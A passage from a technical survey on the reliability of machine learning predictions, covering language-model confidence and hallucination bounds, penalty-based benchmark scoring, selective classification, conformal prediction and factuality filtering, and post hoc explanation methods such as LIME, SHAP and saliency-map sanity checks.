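The guesses were about equally good, so nearly all the difference comes from the confidence. But some of the chat models are older and much smaller, which could explain some of the gap. *Confidence Bench* offers a cleaner comparison because it runs the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Raising the effort from low to standard probably helped, although the improvement is not much larger than the variation between runs. High effort brought no further gain.

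Results on mathematics problems are less encouraging. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three small open models. The models gave a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

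Developers can try to train this away by rewarding calibration. One common method rewards each answer with z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier penalty, which makes the average reward highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. Training Qwen3-8B this way lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC. The model had moved its usual confidence values closer to its average accuracy without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

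This happens because, in this kind of training, a model learns only from what it writes. If it states a confidence of 0.2 once in a thousand answers, the reward can adjust its tendency to state 0.2 only on those rare occasions. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that the size of the adjustment is at most proportional to how often the model already uses the value. They therefore train the model on a wide range of confidence values first. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4. Adding this step improved calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

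Gani and colleagues asked whether the wording of a model's reasoning ("clearly", "perhaps") matches its internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is right. They compared two ordinary models with versions trained to reason, and found that the training alone didn't improve the match. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, answered 87% of olympiad mathematics problems correctly but 11% of expert questions. The decisiveness of its language, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.75 on the mathematics problems to 0.55 on the expert questions. A reader who takes long, assured reasoning as a sign of a correct answer would often be misled.

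### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. With two co-authors, they extended the argument to questions and answers in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and then in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The *Nature* paper also allows for replies of "I don't know".

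Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out one person's from another's. Suppose the training text contains 100 million true statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share that appear only once, here 20%, as a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will give a new birthday. So about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and it will have a 1 in 365 chance of guessing each one correctly.

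The number of birthdays seen once indicates how many birthdays are missing. The model doesn't necessarily get the ones seen once wrong, since it may have memorised them.

The general proof links writing statements to judging them. Any language model can be used as a classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, measured on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. For an unseen birthday, no classifier can do better than chance, so its error rate is a half. Doubling that gives 1, which means nearly everything the model writes about such birthdays will be wrong.

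For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them that are the only mention of a fact, and δ measures miscalibration. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. In the example, s is 0.20 and the next two terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a calibrated model will be wrong on at least 18% of birthday questions. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that comes close to this limit. It recalls every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for the rest.

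A language model can be calibrated and still make up dates, because "calibrated" here refers to the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text. For a birthday absent from its training data, the model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, and each date is correct with that frequency. A weather forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain without asserting that it will rain, but when a language model generates a date from its probabilities, the text states that date as fact and the reader never sees the 1/365.

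A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer. If it replies "I don't know" about every unseen birthday, it makes no errors. But the training text in the example always gives a date, so the model's output no longer matches that pattern, which raises δ to 0.20 and pushes the bound below zero. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that models trained to be truthful should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Their confidence scores for the answers they do give can still be perfectly calibrated. Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough, because a model that imitates the text will decline only as often as the text does and otherwise still guess when it lacks the answer.

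The theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary, that each can be written in only one way, and that questions resemble the training text. It applies to a model that has had only its initial training and has no search engine. Models also make errors that the theorem does not explain. They have often invented references, even though the titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so few titles should be facts seen only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

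### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so the best policy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little.

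They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |

GPT-5-mini scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored lower only because it declined to answer more often. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time and o4-mini 20.2%.

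The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering pays only if p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for three levels of p.

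| Threshold t | Cost of an error | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely when there is none and abstain when it is high. They tested this on four models from 2025, using a simple form of the agreement method in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered every model's score, with the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 per error, the same check raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose.

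Stating the penalty didn't make the models good at estimating whether their answers were right. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. The rule relies on a model being able to distinguish an answer with a 95% chance of being right from one with an 80% chance. At a penalty of 9, a model that mistakes an 80% chance for a 95% chance loses an average of one point per answer.

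The mathematics shows that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from that scoring. GPT-5-mini often abstained even though the standard benchmarks gave it no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a model that responds well to stated penalties could still guess too much in ordinary use.

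### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark with a penalty of this kind. The benchmark's 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in economically important fields (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. When the company launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

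The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* defines it as the proportion of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. Among 2025 models, the article gives rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

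The rate can change a great deal while a model's knowledge changes little. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's flagship model at maximum effort had dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. (In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later figures aren't comparable with these.)

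A low rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right, because the rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model got wrong or declined. Suppose two models both have a rate of 50%. One is right on 80% of all questions and wrong on 10%, so 11% of the answers it gives are wrong. The other is right on 20% and wrong on 40%, so 67% of its answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In an autumn 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, was right on 67% of the questions and had a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 43, so it must have been wrong on about 24%, which gives a rate of nearly three-quarters.

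The rate doesn't measure calibration either, because the benchmark records whether a model answered but not how confident it was. A model could get a low rate by declining 96% of questions at random, without recognising which answers it lacked. Its accuracy would then be very low, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy. Both figures describe difficult factual questions that a model answers from memory, and a chatbot with a search engine may make far fewer errors on them.

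## Abstaining and giving sets of answers at a stated error rate

To use a confidence score, the hospital needs a rule for what to do at each score. A simple one is abstention, where the model gives its output if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise a radiologist reads the image. Here is how that rule would have worked on the 1,000 outputs that the hospital sorted by score to check calibration.

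| Threshold | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 26 of 900 | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 16 of 800 | 2.0% |

Suppose a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images, and it can abstain when its score for an image falls below a threshold. Plotting the error rate on the answered images against the share answered, for every threshold, gives a curve. If the 50 errors had the 50 lowest scores, the model could answer 95% of the images without a mistake. If the scores had nothing to do with correctness, the error rate would stay near 5% however often the model abstained. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, judge models by how far their curves fall short of the curve they would have if every error scored lower than every correct answer.

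The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If the hospital halved every score and the threshold, the model would answer the same images, although its scores would be badly miscalibrated. But the perfectly calibrated constant score described earlier gives no way to choose which images to answer. Abstention therefore depends more on discrimination than on calibration. Rabanser and Papernot confirmed this with networks that sort photographs into 100 categories. Temperature scaling lowered the networks' ECE but barely brought their curves closer to the ideal. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order of the scores.

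Calibration matters when people choose a threshold by treating the score as the probability that an answer is right. Under the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, for example, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t. A hospital with labelled cases can instead test different thresholds on those cases to find a good one.

### A threshold with a bound on its error rate

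The 2% error rate at a threshold of 0.9 comes from only 800 answers, and a hospital that compares many thresholds may pick one whose error rate was low by chance. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method that deals with both problems. It sorts the labelled cases by score, tries a threshold in the middle and calculates an upper bound on the error rate from the exact binomial distribution. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold, which answers more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each try halves the range, so 1,000 cases need only ten tries. The method allows each bound a 0.5% chance of being lower than the true error rate, so the chance that any of the ten is too low is at most 5%.

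If the search ends at a threshold of 0.9, the hospital can state with 95% confidence that at most 3.7% of the model's answers are wrong. If it had fixed that threshold in advance, the bound would be 3.0%.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) discusses another procedure, in which the hospital lists its thresholds in a fixed order before it sees any labels, tests them one by one and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The argument fails if the hospital continues after a failure and picks a later threshold that passes.

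Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on three collections of photographs, using bounds that hold with 99.9% confidence. The table gives some of the results for two of the collections.

| Photographs | Target error rate | Answer rate | Error rate on separate test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
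| ImageNet | 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |

The CIFAR-10 network was right 93.5% of the time without abstaining, so it had to decline about a fifth of the images to reach a 1% error rate. The ImageNet network was wrong on about a quarter of the images when it answered nearly all of them, and it had to decline three in four to reach a 2% error rate. Newer networks make fewer errors and would have to decline less often for the same error rate.

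*ShiftGuard* (2026) gives a similar bound for a fixed list of thresholds. It states that the guarantee concerns an error rate in a population and doesn't apply to individual images or to arbitrary shifts. In the hospital's test, 16 of the model's errors had scores above 0.9, and the rule would have passed all of them to a doctor. A shift can also make the ordering worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that curves fell further below the ideal as they distorted photographs more heavily, and that the curves also fell short on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data.

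### Returning several labels

Instead of abstaining, a model can return a set of labels that probably includes the right one. Suppose the hospital has a second model, which gives probabilities for four labels: healthy, pneumonia, heart failure and collapsed lung. Conformal prediction, a technique that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over several decades, turns these probabilities into sets with a guaranteed coverage, meaning the share of cases in which the set contains the right label. (Papers on abstention often use "coverage" for the answer rate.)

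The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs some labelled cases that played no part in training. With 99 such calibration cases and a target of at most 10% misses, it works like this:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which is high when a label fits an image badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label.
2. Calculate this score for the right label of each of the 99 cases.
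3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure, 0.10 for collapsed lung and 0.05 for healthy gets the set "pneumonia or heart failure". An image with a probability of 0.97 for pneumonia gets "pneumonia" alone.

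The proof that this works needs only one assumption about the data, called exchangeability: the 99 calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. Random draws from one population satisfy it. Consider the scores of the right labels for all 100 cases, including the new one, whose right label nobody knows yet. If there are no ties, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no higher than the cut-off exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so

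P(the set contains the right label) = P(rank ≤ 90) = 90/100.

For n calibration cases and a target miss rate of α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The same argument gives

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 99 cases and a 10% target error rate, the general range for coverage is 90% to 91%, and the true coverage is exactly 90% because 100 × 0.9 is a whole number. Ties can raise coverage above this range but never lower it below. With fewer than nine cases, k is larger than n, so the cut-off is infinite and every set contains all four labels.

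The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one by returning larger sets, so the size of the sets indicates how useful the model is. The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples that the hospital could have drawn. With the 99 cases it drew, coverage for future patients might be 87% or 93%, since the standard deviation across samples is about three points. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation would be about one point.

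The exchangeability argument doesn't carry over directly to abstention, because raising the threshold can increase or decrease the error rate among the answers given. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses this by limiting how much the choice of threshold can depend on any one case.

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* points out that when a model has only two labels, returning both amounts to abstaining. Doctors should be careful with single-label sets, because these can be wrong more often than the overall error rate. For example, if half the patients get both labels, their sets always contain the correct one, so 90% coverage overall means that only 80% of the single-label sets are correct.

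A set with several labels also may not match the diagnoses an expert would consider. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, experts labelled images of cervical cells, and the conformal sets exactly matched the experts' sets of labels only about a third of the time.

### Coverage for groups and for individual patients

Coverage of 90% overall can mean 95% coverage for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the remaining tenth, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25.

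In real data, differences in coverage between classes can be smaller but still matter. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports a test on chest X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia or not. Overall coverage was 90.0%, matching the target, but it was 84.2% for one class and 92.0% for the other. These figures imply that the first class made up about a quarter of the images. If it made up three quarters and coverage within each class stayed the same, overall coverage would fall to about 86%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that the coverage guarantee fails when either the label frequencies or the images shift.

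A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like her, so that the set has a 90% chance of containing the right label whatever her image. Earlier work, which Barber and colleagues restate, proved that without assumptions about the distribution, no informative method can promise this. If no two patients have the same image, she could be an exception to any pattern in the calibration cases. When the prediction is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the promise requires ranges of infinite average length. When it is a label, *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the set of all labels as the only solution. A method that may use chance could instead return every label to a random 90% of patients and an empty set to the rest, which is just as useless.

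Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group, however defined, that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of patients, fall in one group containing 10% of patients, that group's miss rate is only 5%. But 99.5% coverage requires much wider ranges than 95% coverage. They proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better than this kind of approach.

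If the hospital names the groups that matter, it can run the procedure separately in each group, with a separate cut-off, and the proof holds within each. This requires more labelled cases. With 99 per group, the 48 combinations of hospital, sex, age band and scanner described earlier would require 4,752.

Separate cut-offs don't work directly when groups overlap, since a patient may be both over 80 and X-rayed in bed. Barber and colleagues propose calculating a cut-off for each group and giving each patient the largest one that applies to her, which may make her set larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) achieves exact coverage for any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows groups defined by the correct label, such as patients who do have pneumonia, and its coverage gets closer to the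 target as the number of cases per group grows. As with multicalibration, these guarantees apply only to the listed groups.

### Filtering what a language model writes

A language model can't return a set of every text that might be right, because there are too many. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead proposes removing claims from a text. Like adding labels to a set, this makes the result less specific but more likely to be right. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true in more possible circumstances than "Lincoln was born in Kentucky in 1809".

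They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split each reply into separate claims. To score a claim, they sampled five more replies to the same question and counted how many contained it. Suppose a calibration reply has claims with scores of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 2 is false. Removing every claim that scores 2 or less removes the false one, so this reply needs a cut-off just above 2. With 99 calibration replies and a target error rate of 10%, the method uses the 90th smallest of the cut-offs that the replies need. By the same argument about ranks, a new reply has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim after filtering, though this counts replies left with no claims at all.

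Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's short biographies that were free of false claims from about 25% to about 80%, and left around half of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share of fully correct replies by about 15 points and removed only 10% of the claims. These results come from 50 questions of each kind, which Mohri and Hashimoto labelled by hand. They repeatedly split the 50 at random, using half to set the cut-off and half to test it, and the share of correct replies had a standard deviation of about nine points across the splits.

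Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, that the method can remove nearly all claims. They compared it with their own method on existing collections of replies, mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of claims that survived at three targets. Each target is the share of replies that should have no false claims left.

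| | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, single cut-off | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Medical answers, newer method | 71% | 50% | 30% |
| Biographies, single cut-off | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Biographies, newer method | 43% | 25% | 13% |

Both methods met the targets overall. Only 2% of the claims in biographies remained, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto kept half, so the share kept must depend heavily on the replies and on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones.

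With the single cut-off, one false claim with a high score determines the cut-off needed for a whole calibration reply. Noh and colleagues instead use three language models to estimate the probability that each claim is true, then multiply the probabilities, starting with the highest. If a reply's claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a cut-off of 0.90 keeps the first three claims. They also set a separate cut-off for each group of questions. Even so, the method has to remove 70% of what the model wrote for 95% of medical answers to be free of false claims. It would probably remove less from the replies of a newer model that makes fewer false claims.

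In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that were given a reference text. When the factuality target was high, many filtered replies were empty or contained nothing useful, so the researchers also measured how often a reply still had enough correct information to answer the question. Filtering cannot raise this rate, because it only removes claims.

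The guarantee also requires the calibration replies to resemble the replies being filtered. When Noh and colleagues set their cut-offs on easier medical questions and tested them on harder ones, between 65% and 77% of replies were fully correct, depending on the group, against a target of 80%. Resampling the calibration questions to resemble the harder ones raised this to between 75% and 84%, though in one group the share of claims that survived filtering fell from 77% to 56%. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that are close in meaning to the new ones. Both methods need a sample of the new questions, but no labels for them.

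Changing the model can also break the guarantee. Chen and colleagues set cut-offs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct replies could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test replies with plausible false ones. Putting enough false claims into the calibration replies as well returned the share to the target, but far more of the filtered replies were empty.

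## What explanations of single predictions reveal

A conformal set can include the right label 90% of the time without giving a doctor a reason for any label in it. Developers often look for reasons in post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Such an explanation doesn't directly show whether the output is correct, since a heat map can accurately mark the hazy patch behind a pneumonia prediction even when the patch isn't pneumonia. It might still expose a fault in the model, such as a shortcut that a held-out test misses because the shortcut also works on the test images.

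### What goes in and what comes out

| Method | What the user supplies, besides the model | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One input and the output to explain | A number for each pixel, word or other feature |
| Concept activation | Example images of a concept and a label, such as "pneumonia" | A score for how much the concept affects that label |
| Ranking of training examples | One input and the training data | The training examples in order of influence on that input |

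The simplest feature attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image. LIME hides random parts of the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results.

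SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a model predicts the risk of pneumonia from temperature and heart rate, and its average output over a group of comparison patients is 0.10. Replacing all their temperatures with one new patient's raises the average to 0.30, replacing only their heart rates with hers raises it to 0.20, and replacing both raises it to 0.70. Temperature adds 0.20 if it is replaced first and 0.50 if it is replaced second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.35. The same calculation gives heart rate 0.25. The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between her predicted risk and the comparison group's original average.

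TCAV, a common concept activation method, starts with images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag in the corner. It trains a linear classifier to distinguish the model's activations for these images from its activations for other images. The classifier's weights define a direction, and TCAV measures how the model's score for a label changes as the activations move in that direction. The result describes a label in general rather than one prediction, and it covers only the concepts someone chose to test.

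Influence functions rank training examples by estimating how the model's error on one input would change if a training example counted for slightly more. The estimate is

influence = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train,

where the two g's are the gradients of the error on the test input and the training example with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The formula saves developers from retraining the model for every example, but it can be inaccurate for deep networks.

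### Snow behind the wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, makes the best-known case for such explanations. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

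Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course then looked at ten of the classifier's outputs. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten outputs, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look at the two errors, which already pointed to snow.

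The researchers had built this classifier to be bad, so a second experiment in the paper is a better example of a fault that test accuracy hid. In it, two classifiers sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The researchers trained one on the original posts, which contained giveaways such as authors' names, and the other on a version with many of these removed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
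|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer relying on the held-out test would have picked the worse classifier, which was barely better than guessing on the new pages. People recruited online, without machine learning expertise, usually picked the better one after comparing explanations of the classifiers' predictions for up to six posts. In another experiment, similar recruits marked words that seemed irrelevant, and deleting those words made the worse classifier more accurate on the new pages. They could do this because an author's name is obviously a poor guide to what a post is about.

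LIME's results also depend on how it hides part of an input. *LIMEtree* (2020) questions the importance of snow in the famous husky picture on these grounds. If LIME replaces a patch of snow with its average colour, the new patch is off-white and still looks like snow, so the output may hardly change even if the model relies on snow. (In the 2016 experiment, the stronger evidence for the snow shortcut is the classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photographs.)

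*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) modifies LIME to fill the hidden parts of an image with realistic generated content instead of grey. In one example, ordinary LIME greyed out parts of a photograph of a dog, and the model's top label for four of the five altered copies was "paper towel". LIME's maps of that photograph looked random from run to run, while the new method consistently marked the dog's eye. But ordinary LIME was more stable on many images of birds and medium-sized objects.

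### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone growth, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

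They then checked that the shortcut had worked. A model counted as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes switched the output to the chosen class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. Because they knew which models were faulty, they could score the explanations with three measures:

- **Known signal detection** compares a faulty model's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that marks only the signal. High similarity is good.
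- **Cause for concern** compares the explanations that faulty and sound models produce for ordinary images. High similarity means that a user who sees only ordinary images gets no warning.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' explanations of images that contain the signal. High similarity means that a sound model can look faulty. A variant compares the sound model's explanation with the ideal one for the faulty model.

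On the scale used for the visual similarity of heat maps, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the results for hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
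| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: sound model's map against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when a faulty model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when a sound model did not use it. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty model's (0.76 against 0.71). The maps mostly failed to highlight the blurred background, even for models that relied on it.

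Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no reliable warning of a fault when the user saw only ordinary images. The table supports this less clearly, because for three of the four methods, the maps from faulty and sound models were only weakly similar. But two sound models can also produce different maps, and a developer with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as particular finger joints, the scores didn't distinguish faulty models from sound ones. A program that finds concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripe or the blur.

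When training examples were ranked for a tagged image, a faulty model's top examples included more tagged images. To detect the fault this way, a user would have to pick a tagged image and notice the pattern. A common quality measure for these rankings is the share of top examples from the same class as the test image. This share was higher for faulty models, which made them look better.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

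| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations lowered people's ratings of the faulty model, but the median rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only among those who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw concept scores. People who saw training examples rated the sound and faulty models the same. The study covers only image models with artificial shortcuts, and real shortcuts may be easier or harder to spot.

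### Explanations that ignore the model

Some heat maps mark plausible parts of an image without depending much on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two ways to test for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, which left its test accuracy at chance. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining anything the model learned about how images relate to labels.

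The gradient and GradCAM, which uses the last layer that scans for local patterns, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. This may help explain its results in the 2022 tests, where it was best at marking a tag that the model used but also often marked one that the model ignored. For Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values changed immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

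Whether a method passes these checks can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed. Researchers often cite the weight check as evidence for newer methods. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, an image model's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but the map can still misrepresent how the model uses the marked pixels.

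### Two explanations of one output

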